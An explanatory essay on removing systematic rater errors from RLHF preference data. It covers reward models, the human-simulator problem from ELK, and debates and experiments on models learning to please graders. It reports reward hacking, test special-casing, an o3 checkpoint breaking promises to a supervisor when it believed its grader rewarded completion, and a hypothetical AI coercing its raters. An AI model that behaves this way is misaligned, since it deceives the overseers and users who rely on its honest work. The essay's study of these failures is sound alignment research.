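# Removing Systematic Rater Errors from Human Feedback Data

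## How models learn from ratings, and what a systematic rating error is

Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains an AI model on people's judgments of its outputs. Chatbot developers rely on it because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, but most people can read two answers and say which is better. The raters decide what "better" means, so if they make consistent errors, the training signal will contain those errors too, and the model may end up producing answers that raters approve of instead of good ones. One proposed remedy is to find the wrong ratings and correct them. Judging that remedy requires knowing how ratings change a model's behaviour and which wrong ratings make the model worse.

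### From a comparison to a trained model

Training on ratings starts with a language model that can already write fluent answers because it has learned to predict the next word across a huge body of text. Developers collect prompts, generate two or more answers to each, and show the answers to a rater (a person or, often, another model), who marks the better one. A prompt, two answers and the rater's choice make up a preference pair, and a training set may hold many thousands of these pairs.

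In an invented example, someone taking a statin, a common type of cholesterol drug, asks whether grapefruit juice is safe. Answer A is short and confident: "Yes, grapefruit juice is perfectly safe with statins." Answer B is tentative: "It depends on the statin. Grapefruit can raise blood levels of simvastatin and atorvastatin but has little effect on pravastatin or rosuvastatin, so it may be worth asking a pharmacist." B is correct, and following A would be risky for some patients. But a rater without medical training can't easily tell, and A sounds like it was written by someone who knows the subject. In this example, 70 out of 100 raters choose A.

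Raters are too slow to judge every answer a model writes during training, so developers fit a stand-in, the reward model. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number, the score. The link between scores and labels is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking items from paired comparisons. If the two answers have scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the probability that a rater prefers A is

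$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

With scores of 1.50 for A and 0.65 for B, the gap is 0.85 and the probability is about 0.70. Training works in the opposite direction, from labels to scores. For each pair, the training algorithm uses the formula to compute the probability of the label the rater chose, takes the negative logarithm of that probability as the loss, and adjusts the reward model to reduce the total loss. If 70 of 100 raters chose A, the loss for that pair is lowest when the gap equals ln(0.70/0.30), or about 0.85.

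The formula depends only on the difference between the two scores. Adding ten points to both changes nothing, so no score means "true" or "acceptable" on its own. The formula also doesn't include whether an answer is true. Training fits the scores to make the raters' choices likely, so in the statin case the wrong answer gets the higher score.

Last comes the policy, the model that developers actually want to deploy. It writes answers to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm shifts the policy toward answers with higher scores. Developers usually subtract a penalty when the policy drifts far from the model it started as. Without one, the policy tends to find answers that score well by exploiting a flaw in the reward instead of doing the task, a failure known as reward hacking. (Some methods skip the separate reward model. Direct preference optimization,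 for instance, applies the Bradley-Terry formula to the policy's own probabilities, but it still depends on the same labels.)

Raters never read most of the answers that this last stage scores, so the reward model has to extrapolate from features that the labelled pairs had in common. If confident answers won often enough in the statin pair and others like it, the reward model will score confident wording higher on a question about insulin doses that no rater ever saw. A policy with the right facts can earn that higher score honestly, by stating them firmly. It can also earn the score by sounding sure when it lacks the facts or when the honest answer is "it depends".

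### Random and systematic errors

We can say that the 70 raters chose wrongly only if we have a more reliable verdict than theirs, which we call the reference judgment. Here it comes from a pharmacist with a table of drug interactions. A disagreement case is a training example on which the rater's verdict differs from the truth. An audit is a second, more careful check of the ratings, meant to find such cases.

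A random error is a wrong rating that no feature of the case predicts, such as when a rater who knows that B is right clicks on A by mistake. A systematic error can be predicted from features of the case, the answer or the rater. The raters who chose A because it sounded sure will make much the same mistake with the next confident wrong answer about a medicine, so anyone who knows this can predict which pairs they will get wrong.

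Random and systematic errors affect the fitted scores very differently. Suppose 100 pharmacists rate the statin pair and ten of them misclick. The labels then split 90 to 10 in favour of B, and the best-fitting gap is ln 9, or about 2.2 points, in B's favour. The misclicks shrink the gap, but the right answer still scores higher. With the lay raters, the gap is 0.85 points in favour of A. Ten thousand more ratings from the same population would only make the estimate of that wrong gap more precise.

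Majority voting, a common way to clean up labels, likewise reduces errors only when each rater is right more than half the time. Suppose three raters judge each pair independently, and the verdict of at least two is kept. If each rater is wrong 10 percent of the time, the majority is wrong only 2.8 percent of the time. If each is wrong 70 percent of the time, the majority is wrong 78.4 percent of the time. In the second case, voting makes the labels worse but also makes them look more trustworthy, because several raters judged each pair.

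A systematic error can affect the reward model even when most raters vote correctly. Suppose only 30 out of 100 lay raters wrongly prefer answer A, so B gets the higher score, as it should. Across the whole dataset, the wrong votes still favor confident wording, and the reward model can lower its loss by adding a few points for confidence itself. Misclicks favor confident and tentative answers equally, so they don't create a similar bonus that a policy could learn to exploit.

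How clearly random and systematic errors can be separated depends on what information the model has. In *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger*, an article on Arbital, a website that explains AI alignment and mathematics, an AI system is to learn the concept "strawberry" from a person who presses a button whenever she sees a strawberry on a pedestal. One day she slips on a banana peel and presses the button when the pedestal holds a scarf. Neither strawberries nor her beliefs explain that label, but a system with information about the control room floor would predict the labels better if it took the banana peel into account. For an auditor, the comparable information might be the rater's identity or the number of hours into a shift. Errors that look random in a file of prompts and answers can turn out to be quite regular once those columns are added.

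### Two kinds of model, and where they part

A goodness-tracker is a model whose behaviour follows what is actually good or true, while an approval-predictor follows what it predicts the rating process will reward. The table compares them on four medical questions, each with two candidate answers. The last two columns show the answer each model would favour.

| Question and the two answers | Correct answer | Rater's choice | Goodness-tracker | Approval-predictor |
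|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do antibiotics cure a cold? "No" or "They might" | "No" | "No" | "No" | "No" |
| How long does a flu vaccination protect? "About a season" or "For life" | "About a season" | "About a season" | "About a season" | "About a season" |
| Can a cough last two weeks after a cold? "I think it can" or "Probably not" | "I think it can" | "I think it can" | "I think it can" | "I think it can" |
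| Is grapefruit juice safe with statins? "Yes, perfectly" or "It depends on the statin" | "It depends on the statin" | "Yes, perfectly" | "It depends on the statin" | "Yes, perfectly" |

The two models agree on the first three questions, so a developer could add a thousand more pairs like these without learning which model the training had produced. They differ only on the statin question, where the rater was wrong and the label matches the approval-predictor. An ordinary evaluation wouldn't help much. If the test labels come from the same raters, the goodness-tracker matches three of the four labels and the approval-predictor matches all four, so the approval-predictor looks like the better model.

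Both names describe only what a model does, and the same row of the table can have several causes. A model may favour "Yes, perfectly" because its training text never covered grapefruit and statins, in which case a corrected label would teach it a fact. It may have learned a shallow rule that favours confident wording, which requires no understanding of raters. Or it may accurately represent both the drug interaction and what raters believe, and base its output on what raters believe. The worry about approval-predictors is mostly about this last case, because the model has the right answer internally but gives the wrong one. Real models are presumably mixtures, with truth carrying more weight on some topics and approval on others.

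### Where the worry came from

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who later helped develop training from human preferences, drew the contrast in his 2015 essay "Two Kinds of Generalization". He imagined two systems for labelling videos. One predicts the label a human would assign. The other builds its own mapping between descriptions and videos, roughly as a human brain does, and its target is what the video shows rather than a person's response. Both could do well on the same training labels.

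The strawberry article makes a stronger claim about which of the two concepts predicts the labels better. Each label is the last step in a causal chain in which a farm grows a strawberry, someone puts it on the pedestal, and the labeller sees it, forms a belief and presses the button. A concept defined late in the chain, such as "things that make the labeller think of a strawberry", reflects all the earlier steps and the labeller's mistakes. If a few convincing plastic strawberries get into the training data, this concept fits the labels better than one defined early in the chain, which leaves those mistakes out. Arbital concludes that for a sufficiently advanced system, the best classifier will always take the labeller into account. This conclusion is about the best possible predictor, which training may not find in practice. The article also says that the problem does not look impossible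 to handle with machine learning methods.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, gave these two possibilities the names most later discussion uses. In its scenario, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault that people can see only through a camera. One part of the system, the predictor, forecasts what the camera will show. Developers train a second part, the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there, using human answers for scenes simple enough for people to understand. The reporter could become a "direct translator", which bases its answers on the predictor's internal picture of events, or a "human simulator", which predicts what a person watching the video would conclude. Both give the same answers on simple scenes. But if a thief takes the diamond and tampers with the camera so that it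 still shows the diamond, the direct translator reports the theft, while the human simulator reports that the diamond is still there.

In most of that report, Christiano and colleagues assume error-free labels and ask what would make training settle on the direct translator when both reporters fit the data equally well. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI*, a blog post for general readers, compares such a tie to a coin flip. Christiano and colleagues say that if the human ever makes an error, training favors the human simulator, because it reproduces the error correctly. They leave the details to an appendix because they see many promising ways to reduce or tolerate errors in the data and think the tie is more likely to be the fundamental obstacle.

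The human simulator differs slightly from the approval-predictor. *Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve*, a forum post about the report, describes it as reasoning much as a human would, without using the predictor's better knowledge, and warns against picturing it as a system that tries to look good to people. It gets hard questions wrong because it can't answer them. The post also suggests that a model trained on a perfect set of questions and answers would more naturally learn to work out the answer than to predict what people think, and that it becomes more likely to learn to predict people as the data shows more human bias. This is an intuition about which objective is simpler, and the post gives no experimental evidence for it. Correcting ratings relies on a similar hope.

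Eliezer Yudkowsky gave the best-known statement of the worry that models will learn raters' errors in item 20 of his 2022 essay "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities", which argues that advanced AI will by default kill everyone. He writes that these errors are "regular, compactly describable, predictable", so the best predictive explanation of human answers includes the errors. Compact description matters because models learn short rules easily during training. "Lay raters favour confident answers about medicines" is one such rule, and it covers thousands of wrong labels. Ten thousand misclicks have no short description, so a model could reproduce them only by memorising each one.

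Yudkowsky also says that perfectly learning and perfectly maximising the rewards that human operators assign would kill the operators. This claim depends on further assumptions about very powerful systems. One can reject it and still accept the point about prediction, which also applies to the example of the chatbot and the bottle of statins. Christiano and colleagues had already noted, in discussing the strawberry problem, that Yudkowsky seemed to put more weight on data quality than they did. They saw this as a different judgment about which part of the same problem to work on first.

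## Why correcting errors should help, and where the argument fails

The usual argument for correcting ratings treats training as a choice between two explanations of the labels, either that they follow the truth or that they follow what raters approve of. Training produces a goodness-tracker if it settles on the first explanation and an approval-predictor if it settles on the second. Basic probability theory shows which labels decide between the explanations and how much each label counts.

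### The odds between two explanations

Neither explanation has to be certain about any label. Suppose each gives 95 percent probability to the label it expects and leaves 5 percent for the other one, to allow for misclicks. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence, every label multiplies the odds between the two explanations by the ratio of the probabilities they gave it:

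$$\frac{P(\text{rater} \mid \text{labels})}{P(\text{truth} \mid \text{labels})} = \frac{P(\text{rater})}{P(\text{truth})} \times \prod_i \frac{P(\text{label}_i \mid \text{rater})}{P(\text{label}_i \mid \text{truth})}$$

On the question of whether antibiotics cure a cold, the correct answer is "No" and the rater chose "No". Both explanations assigned that label a probability of 95 percent, so the ratio is 1 and the odds don't move. If the rater had misclicked, both would have assigned the label 5 percent, and the ratio would still be 1. On the statin question, the rater chose "Yes, perfectly". The rater explanation assigned that label 95 percent and the truth explanation assigned it 5 percent, so the odds shift by a factor of 19 towards the rater explanation.

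Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition. A factor of 19 (0.95/0.05) becomes log2(19), or about 4.25 bits, where one bit doubles the odds. Suppose the truth explanation starts 100 bits ahead, or about 10^30 to one, perhaps because describing raters and their habits adds a lot of complexity. After 23 systematic errors the truth explanation is still ahead by about 2 bits, and the 24th error puts the rater explanation ahead. A million more pairs on which rater and truth agree wouldn't change the result.

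The figure of 24 depends on how much room each explanation leaves for surprises:

| Probability given to an unexpected label | Bits per systematic error | Errors that cancel a 100-bit head start |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6.63 | 16 |
| 5% | 4.25 | 24 |
| 20% | 2.00 | 50 |
| 40% | 0.58 | 171 |

Even the last row is a small number next to a real training set. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), for instance, about 1.2 percent of the 15,599 worked solutions that passed an automatic filter still cheated, which comes to roughly 187. (How many errors it takes to shift a real model is a question for measurement, and this calculation can't answer it.)

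The rater explanation gains its 4.25 bits only by predicting the wrong label in advance, which is possible for systematic errors but not for misclicks. When the pharmacist changes the statin label to "It depends on the statin", the new label is one to which the truth explanation gave 95 percent and the rater explanation 5 percent. The pair had counted 4.25 bits for the approval-predictor and now counts 4.25 bits against it, a swing of 8.5 bits. Rechecking the antibiotics pair would have achieved nothing. Auditors should therefore spend their time on cases where the two explanations predict different labels, and a fairly small number of these might be enough.

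### What a network may learn instead

Training a neural network doesn't involve this calculation. Gradient descent, the usual training method, starts from one setting of the network's internal numbers and changes them in small steps that reduce the loss. It never compares two finished explanations, and it isn't restricted to these two. A network could also learn to work out most answers properly and memorise the few cases where the label is wrong. It would then fit every training label and still answer new questions truthfully.

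There is decent evidence that small networks do this when the errors are random. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers (the type of network behind chatbots) to add four-digit numbers, using 40,000 sums, 5 percent of which had a random wrong answer. Early on, the networks gave the correct answer to nearly all of the corrupted sums, although they had never seen those answers. They began to memorise the wrong answers only after about 5,000 training steps. By the end, they reproduced almost all of the wrong answers and still solved almost all of the sums they hadn't seen.

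Du and colleagues then read off the network's provisional answer after each layer as it produced a memorised error. At the second layer, the provisional first digit matched the true sum on about 50 percent of the corrupted examples and the memorised label on about 10 percent. One layer later, the figures were roughly 0 and 100 percent. So the network was still doing the addition and then overwriting the result. In a second task, about chains of relationships between people, the researchers erased the intermediate step that a correct answer needs but a memorised one shouldn't. Recall of the memorised errors got worse too, which suggests that it depends on the same computation that produces correct answers.

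They tested error rates of 2, 5 and 10 percent and acknowledge that the network would stop generalising at some higher rate. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) uses arithmetic tasks with around 80 percent wrong labels. The networks still recovered the underlying rule internally, but fitting the wrong labels suppressed it, and current tools for analysing single neurons couldn't fully separate the rule from the fitted noise.

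These results are encouraging about misclicks but less informative about raters who favour confident answers, because neither experiment used errors with a pattern. When errors follow a pattern, a network can learn a single exception, such as "give the true answer, except on medicines, where you give the confident one", instead of many separate ones.

A network with that patch would fit the labels as well as a full approval-predictor does, but the two would behave differently outside medicine. The patched network would answer a question about tax law truthfully, while the full approval-predictor, having learned a general picture of raters, would also predict their mistakes about tax law. The odds calculation leaves out the patched network because it allows only two candidates, which is probably its least realistic feature. The calculation does identify which labels push in the wrong direction,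 but not how far they will push a given network.

### What a corrected label rules out

The calculation has a second omission, which matters even for an ideal Bayesian. Its rater explanation predicts the labels of *unaided* raters. Once an audit has changed some labels, a better rival to the truth explanation is that labels follow whatever the whole rating process finally records, including the pharmacists' corrections. On the corrected statin pair, this process explanation predicts "It depends on the statin" just as the truth explanation does, so the likelihood ratio between them is 1. The correction is evidence against a model that predicts lay raters, but not against one that predicts audited ratings.

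Suppose, as an invented example, that a dataset contains 1,000 systematic errors and the audit corrects 900 of them. Truth then gains on 900 pairs and loses on 100 against the unaided-rater explanation, for a net lead of about 3,400 bits. Against the process explanation, the 900 corrected pairs make no difference, and the 100 missed ones put truth about 425 bits behind. The process explanation presumably starts further behind than the unaided-rater explanation, because it has to describe both the raters and the auditors, but nobody knows by how many bits.

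The process explanation must also predict which errors the audit will miss, and that depends on how the auditors work. If they check a random 90 percent of the pairs, no feature of a pair indicates whether they checked it. The process explanation can then do no better than assign 90 percent probability to the true label and 10 percent to the rater's error. With the same 900 corrections and 100 misses, its advantage over truth shrinks from 425 bits to about 30. The harm therefore comes mainly from errors that the auditors predictably miss or introduce, not from random gaps in coverage.

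Suppose the auditing pharmacists favor any answer that ends with "ask your pharmacist", even when the question is a trivial one about vitamin C. They judge drug interactions better than the lay raters do, so the corrected dataset is better overall. But the remaining disagreement cases now come from the pharmacists' own errors, and these cases determine which model is selected. A model that learned to predict the audited process would add a referral to every answer, and would score better against the audited labels for doing so.

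No one can find such a problem by examining the labels alone. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) makes the point formally for reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which an automatic checker, such as a set of software tests, replaces human raters. It assumes an observer has the complete training record: every prompt, answer and verdict, along with the policy's parameters, probabilities and gradients. Different assignments of which answers are truly correct can all be consistent with the checker's verdicts. Since true correctness affects training only through those verdicts, the observer can't tell from the record which approved answers are wrong, and better logging wouldn't help. The same reasoning should apply to an audited file of human ratings. Finding the pharmacists' referral habit would require evidence from outside the file, such as a trial that compares what happens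 to patients.

### Raters who know everything

Near the end of *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, a 2023 dialogue, Eli Tyre and the alignment researcher John Wentworth discuss what would happen if the audit were perfect. Tyre had been rereading Yudkowsky's list of lethalities and couldn't see why item 20, on raters' predictable errors, should be lethal. He reasoned that if a reward model is wrong in some places, we lose only some value in those places.

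Wentworth first answered that "bias" is a misleading word for the problem, because it suggests ratings that are nearly right. An approximation is fine if it is roughly right everywhere, he said, but human ratings are wildly wrong in many regions. His examples, given partly from memory, were that people badly underestimate how much a long commute will affect their happiness, and that the queues at a theme park might take up 95 percent of the day but 30 percent of what people remember. One commenter disputed the general principle, arguing that if a score equals true value plus error, and extreme true values are more common than extreme errors, then selecting very hard for a high score still delivers a lot of true value. Another commenter replied that this assumes the error is independent of the value, which is unlikely when the score measures the wrong thing.

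The more important step in Wentworth's argument is the distinction between what a model understands and what it aims at. He expects a capable AI to form a concept of human happiness much like ours, even without labels, but he doubts that its planning will aim at that concept. Training rewards high ratings, so wherever ratings and happiness differ, a model that pursues ratings gets more reward than one that pursues happiness. Tyre described the limiting case, in which every reinforcement event is either neutral or counts in favour of conforming to the rating process. In the odds calculation above, each event would then contribute either zero or 4.25 bits.

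Tyre had a good objection to this. Training will have punished a model for hurting people long before the model has a detailed picture of its raters, and some of that simple aversion might survive. He noticed a difficulty, though. The model has to generalise from "stabbing someone is bad" to something as broad as "violating a person's bodily autonomy is bad", or it will find a form of harm that training never covered. Yet it mustn't generalise so far that all these lessons merge into "do what the rating process scores highly".

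Wentworth described how the second kind of generalisation could go wrong. In a simulated test, a model has the chance to lock its raters into suits that force them to press the approval button. It realises that the real raters are watching and would mark this down, so it refrains, and training rewards that reasoning. Outside the simulation, the same reasoning would lead it to build the suits. Wentworth thinks that more general systems will rely more on this kind of planning and less on trained reflexes. Tyre replied that GPT-4 seemed fairly general but looked more like a collection of overlapping heuristics. Tyre accepted the argument only partly, about as much as he accepts any argument about superintelligence.

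Wentworth also said that the deadly outcome in item 20 depends on a system optimising hard for ratings, and that the item alone is compatible with training on labelled examples working well.

Tyre then asked whether omniscient raters would solve the problem. Wentworth answered that they roughly would, but that training would still leave open whether the AI ends up wanting happy humans or ratings that indicate happy humans, because the two coincide in every training case. Other factors, such as which goal is simpler, would determine which one it learns. AIs with either goal would behave identically during training but could diverge afterwards. Tyre replied that this didn't sound like a minor problem, but that it was a different one from biased ratings.

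This limits what an audit can achieve by correcting errors. Errors give the approval-predictor an advantage, and removing them all only removes that advantage. A model that predicts the audited process would still tie with an honest one, just as the human simulator ties with the direct translator in the problem Christiano and colleagues started from.

Tyre suggested a weaker standard than omniscience, requiring only that raters know everything the AI knows. Wentworth replied "maybe", and added that if people could see into an AI's internals that clearly, they would have better ways to give it a goal than collecting ratings.

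### Do language models reason about raters?

The blogger Zack Davis pressed Wentworth on whether any of this describes real language models. Davis had written a fictional debate between an optimist called Simplicia and a pessimist called Doomimir, and in early 2024 the two men carried it on, with Davis writing Simplicia and Wentworth writing Doomimir. (Wentworth warned that he wouldn't necessarily say everything his character said, especially the harsh parts.)

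Davis began with an experiment in which image classifiers were trained on handwritten digits with twenty random labels for every correct one. The classifiers still did well, provided that the correct label was slightly more common than any single wrong one, so he asked why biased ratings wouldn't also make a model only slightly worse. He then recalled Christiano's two systems for labelling videos. Language models seemed to him to reason using a human-like model of the world, rather than about the people who judge them. He granted that a search over all possible programs for the one with the most reward would find a program that would try to seize the reward button. But actual training slightly adjusts a model that has already learned from internet text, and he thought those details could make a big difference.

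Wentworth replied that exploiting raters doesn't take an exhaustive search. He argued that people easily come up with the idea of bribing a judge, so a model that couldn't think of something similar would be strikingly limited. He pointed to a 2017 experiment in which human judgments trained a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball. The hand learned to hover between the ball and the camera, where it looked to the raters as if it was holding the ball. He had also heard from people who worked with human feedback that larger models exploit rater mistakes more.

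Davis answered that the robot hand had learned from scratch using only rewards, whereas a chatbot gets most of its ability from text, and developers penalise it for moving far from the model trained on text. When asked how to get good ratings, GPT-4 did list incentives for mislabelling, as the seventh of eight ideas. Davis took this as a sign that such reasoning appears on the internet, not that the model was trying to maximise its reward. On the penalty, he cited 2020 work on summaries by Stiennon and colleagues. As they relaxed the penalty, the reward model's scores kept rising, but people's preference for the summaries rose at first and then fell. The summaries were best when the model stayed fairly close to the original.

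Wentworth's reply to that evidence is the strongest part of the exchange for anyone planning an audit. The summary experiment used human ratings to measure success, so it could not detect errors in those ratings. His examples of such errors were falsehoods that nearly everyone believes, detailed citations that no rater has time to check, and choices that work well now but turn out badly in twenty years. None of these would show up as failures in the developers' tests, so the normal cycle of finding and fixing problems would miss them. He also thought that pretraining on text makes such errors easier to exploit, since text is full of information about what people believe and like. A commenter added that the penalty mainly prevents outputs to which the original model assigns almost no probability, so it would do little to prevent threats and promises, which are ordinary language.

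Wentworth asked for experiments that judge a model by something better than its training labels, and cited OpenAI's weak-to-strong research as an example. The researchers trained a large model on labels from a smaller one, then scored the large model against more reliable answers. On language tasks, by Wentworth's rough reading of the graphs, the small model was wrong about 40 percent of the time and the large one copied about 70 percent of those mistakes. Copied mistakes therefore made up about 28 of the large model's roughly 34 percentage points of error.

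Other participants thought he was overcounting, because some questions are hard enough that two models will miss the same ones even if both learn from correct labels. The large models also copied fewer mistakes as the gap in size grew. But one of these critics said the best reason for caution was in an appendix to the same research, which showed that the large model copied many of the small model's errors when they were easy to predict. That condition is the closest to systematic rater error, and the optimistic result was weakest there.

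The handwritten-digit evidence has a similar limit. A commenter noted that the classifiers still worked well even when wrong labels favoured easily confused classes. Wentworth answered that the correct label had always remained at least as common as any other. When the most common wrong label became as common as the correct one, accuracy fell from nearly 90 percent to about 50. In the statin example, 70 of 100 lay raters choose the wrong answer, so it is far more common than the correct one.

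More direct evidence has since come from *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), which studied checkpoints (saved intermediate versions) of OpenAI's o3 model from a reinforcement learning run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. The behaviour of a reward-seeking model, the paper's term for something close to an approval-predictor, depends on what the model believes its grader rewards. To distinguish such a model from a well-intentioned one, the researchers had to create a conflict between the grader and the developers.

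They changed what the model believed by training two copies of a checkpoint on thousands of invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these roles. Each copy then faced a coding task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but could finish only by breaking the promise. A late checkpoint broke it 87 percent of the time when it believed the grader rewarded completion, and 9 percent when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. An early checkpoint broke it 40 and 24 percent of the time, respectively. Over the course of training, the model's honesty had come to depend much more on what it believed the grader rewarded.

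Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models they had trained to please the grader, the users or the leadership. It mostly identified whom each model was trained to please, although the user-pleasing model leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four evaluations. They also tested harmless coding-style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. Across 14 evaluations, deference to the grader grew during training, while behaviour changed little in conflicts that didn't involve the grader. The growth was clear on some evaluations and uncertain on others.

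This weakens Simplicia's position, at least for models trained with a lot of reinforcement learning. Her case assumed a light adjustment after pretraining, and developers have since greatly expanded the reinforcement stage. On evaluations that the researchers built to look for reward-seeking, the o3 checkpoints reasoned explicitly about graders in 30 to 32 percent of transcripts. The implications for correcting ratings are less clear, because the o3 graders were automated and the study doesn't test whether grading mistakes caused the deference. Højmark and colleagues suspect that models learn to follow the grader because doing so works in almost every environment. They also warn that adding training cases, as an audit does, may not remove the behavior, since a model that correctly anticipates the grader scores well on the new cases too.

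### Cheating learned from honest answers

The argument so far assumes that labels are harmless when the rater and the truth agree. If that's right, a dataset containing only such labels shouldn't make a model worse. There are two reasons to doubt this, and the milder one concerns the reward model. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) treated one reward model's scores as the truth and trained other reward models on its preferences. Each trained model then picked the answer it scored highest from several. As the number of answers grew, the true quality of the pick sometimes rose and then fell, even when all the labels were correct. Adding wrong labels or using less data made this worse. A reward model trained on perfect labels is still an estimate, and choosing the highest-scoring answer tends to favor answers that it scores too high.

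The other reason comes from a 2025 experiment by Ariana Azarbal and colleagues, who tried to produce a cheating model from flawless labels. They gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, programming problems with test cases, one of which was wrong. A program could pass every test only by treating the faulty case specially, which counted as a hack. To generate training data, the researchers told the model to pass the tests even if that required special-casing, because otherwise it wouldn't get a reward. With that instruction, it hacked 28 percent of the time.

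The researchers then sampled ten solutions per problem, discarded the hacks, and filtered the rest again with a language model as judge. They also read many of the solutions and removed two or three hacks that the judge had missed, which left 146 honest solutions. Finally, they trained GPT-4o-mini on this set with the cheating instruction deleted from the prompts, so that each example paired a neutral request with an honest solution.

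After this training, the model hacked significantly more than before on new problems of the same kind. When the researchers left the instruction in place during training, hacking went down, as expected. The difference seems to lie in the reasoning that came before each solution. Half of these passages mentioned the test cases, 32 percent stated an intention to pass them, and 20 percent noticed that a test was wrong. In one, the task was to return the smallest of three numbers. The model noticed that the expected output was incorrect, considered a workaround to pass the tests, and then wrote the correct one-line program. The program was honest, but training on the whole passage also taught the model to think about workarounds when nobody had suggested them.

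Another possible explanation was subliminal learning, in which models pass traits to copies of themselves through data that looks unrelated to the trait. This effect is weak or absent between different base models, so the researchers trained other OpenAI models on the same 146 solutions. Hacking rose in GPT-4o but fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which both hacked a lot before this training. Every model, however, hacked more after training with the instruction deleted than after training with it in place. The researchers concluded that the effect isn't purely subliminal, though a subliminal part might explain why it was strongest in GPT-4o-mini itself.

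They had seen the result only in this coding task and a multiple-choice version of it. They said that deleted instructions are almost certainly not why today's leading models cheat. They didn't find the direction of the effect very surprising, but they were surprised that it could outweigh training examples that all ended honestly.

One commenter suspected selection bias, because discarding hacks favours problems where hacking is awkward, and on those a model may talk about cheating without doing it. He predicted that taking one honest solution per problem would at least halve the effect. The researchers replied that they had already sampled that way. Another commenter wondered whether the judge had missed some hacks, though the hand-checking makes this less likely in a set of 146. A third objected to the researchers' comparison of their method with ordinary training on hacks. The two produced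 nearly the same amount of hacking, but the prompts in ordinary training still included the instruction to cheat, so it may have taught the model to follow instructions more than to cheat.

Several people asked for a version of the experiment that trained on the programs alone, without the reasoning, and at least one expected the effect to mostly vanish. If it did, the experiment would show that the labels covered only part of what the training rewarded. The final programs were all correct, but the training also reinforced the reasoning, which nobody had rated. The premise about disagreement cases would then survive in a broader form that counts bad reasoning as an error even when it ends in a good answer. According to a reader of a later experiment with a similar design, stricter filtering of the reasoning weakened the effect without removing it, so the answers may also contribute to the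 effect. The 2025 experiment trained a model to imitate text, and reinforcement learning from ratings might behave differently.

Preliminary work at Anthropic changed models' behaviour without using any judgements of their answers. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues trained models on documents that discuss the tendency of Claude, Anthropic's model, to exploit flaws in its rewards (reward hacking) but contain no demonstrations of it. Reward hacking increased or decreased depending on the documents.

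An auditor who checked only the final programs in the 2025 dataset would have passed all 146. To spot the problem, the auditor would have had to read the reasoning and know that it was generated with different prompts from the ones in the file.

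## Deciding which ratings count as errors

The auditor who passed all 146 programs judged them by whether the final program was correct, and that standard was too narrow. Auditors need to choose a standard before they see the labels. If they decide case by case, they can easily end up counting a rating as an error whenever they prefer the other answer. The file shows only that the rater and the auditor prefer different answers. The disagreement may come from a factual mistake, a lapse of attention, a difference of taste or a dispute over values. Auditors can correct mistakes and lapses without imposing their own preferences.

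### Mistakes, lapses, tastes and values

A factual mistake comes from a false belief about the world, as when lay raters chose "Yes, perfectly" on the statin question. Auditors with different preferences would all find this mistake by checking the pharmacist's table.

A lapse is a rating that breaks the rater's own standard. *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?* (Yeh, Tao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's widely used public set of preference pairs. A user said that board games were a great idea for a date and asked for other activities. The rater chose an answer that suggested board games again over one that suggested dancing, hiking and cooking together. Few people would defend that choice on a second look. An auditor can test for a lapse by showing the same rater the pair again and asking for a reason, without revealing which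 answer the auditor prefers.

Some disagreements between raters reflect taste rather than error. If a traveller asks what to do in a city, one answer may recommend shopping and another the zoo, and which is better depends on what the traveller enjoys. Disagreements about values also persist when raters reconsider, but each side usually thinks the other is wrong. Suppose a woman asks whether to give up her job to look after her father. One answer stresses her duty to him and the other her right to a life of her own. Two raters can agree on every fact of the case and still prefer different answers.

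| Source of the mismatch | Example | What would settle it | What the auditor can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual mistake | Grapefruit juice and statins | A table of drug interactions | Correct the label |
| Lapse | Board games suggested twice | The rater's own second look | Correct it if the rater retracts |
| Taste | Shopping or the zoo | Only the user's preferences | Leave it |
| Value dispute | Job or father | No fact that both sides accept as decisive | Leave the choice, check any factual claims |

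These cases are mixed together in real data. Yeh and colleagues compared the HH-RLHF labels with the rankings of eight reward models that other groups had trained. On 7 percent of the pairs, all eight models ranked the two answers in the opposite order from the human label. The researchers sampled 40 of those pairs, had three new annotators judge them, and examined the cases where the majority also disagreed with the original label. Only 64 percent of these were plain mislabels. Another 18 percent involved subjective questions or different criteria and thresholds. In the last 18 percent, both answers were harmful, false or irrelevant, so neither label was correct. The sample is small, but it suggests that about a third of even the most suspicious labels were not mistakes that swapping the two answers would fix.

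The main reason to leave ratings of taste and value alone is that auditors have no reference judgment to check them against. A "corrected" label would replace the rater's preference with the auditor's, and a model trained to predict the audited labels would learn the auditor's preference. On questions of taste, the rater's preference is also what the developers paid for. Auditors are usually a smaller and more uniform group than raters. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) describe a similar problem in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. OpenAI had selected raters partly for their agreement with its researchers, and other studies found that ChatGPT models became more politically biased after training on ratings. Casper and colleagues say the exact cause is unclear, but an audit that overwrote value judgments would add a second selection,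 this time for agreement with the auditors.

Leaving these labels alone isn't neutral either. A reward model gives each answer a single score, so if 60 percent of raters favour duty to the father, that answer scores higher for everyone. This is a real drawback, but it comes from using a single score to represent a disagreement, and relabelling the majority's choices would only change which group's preferred answer scores lower.

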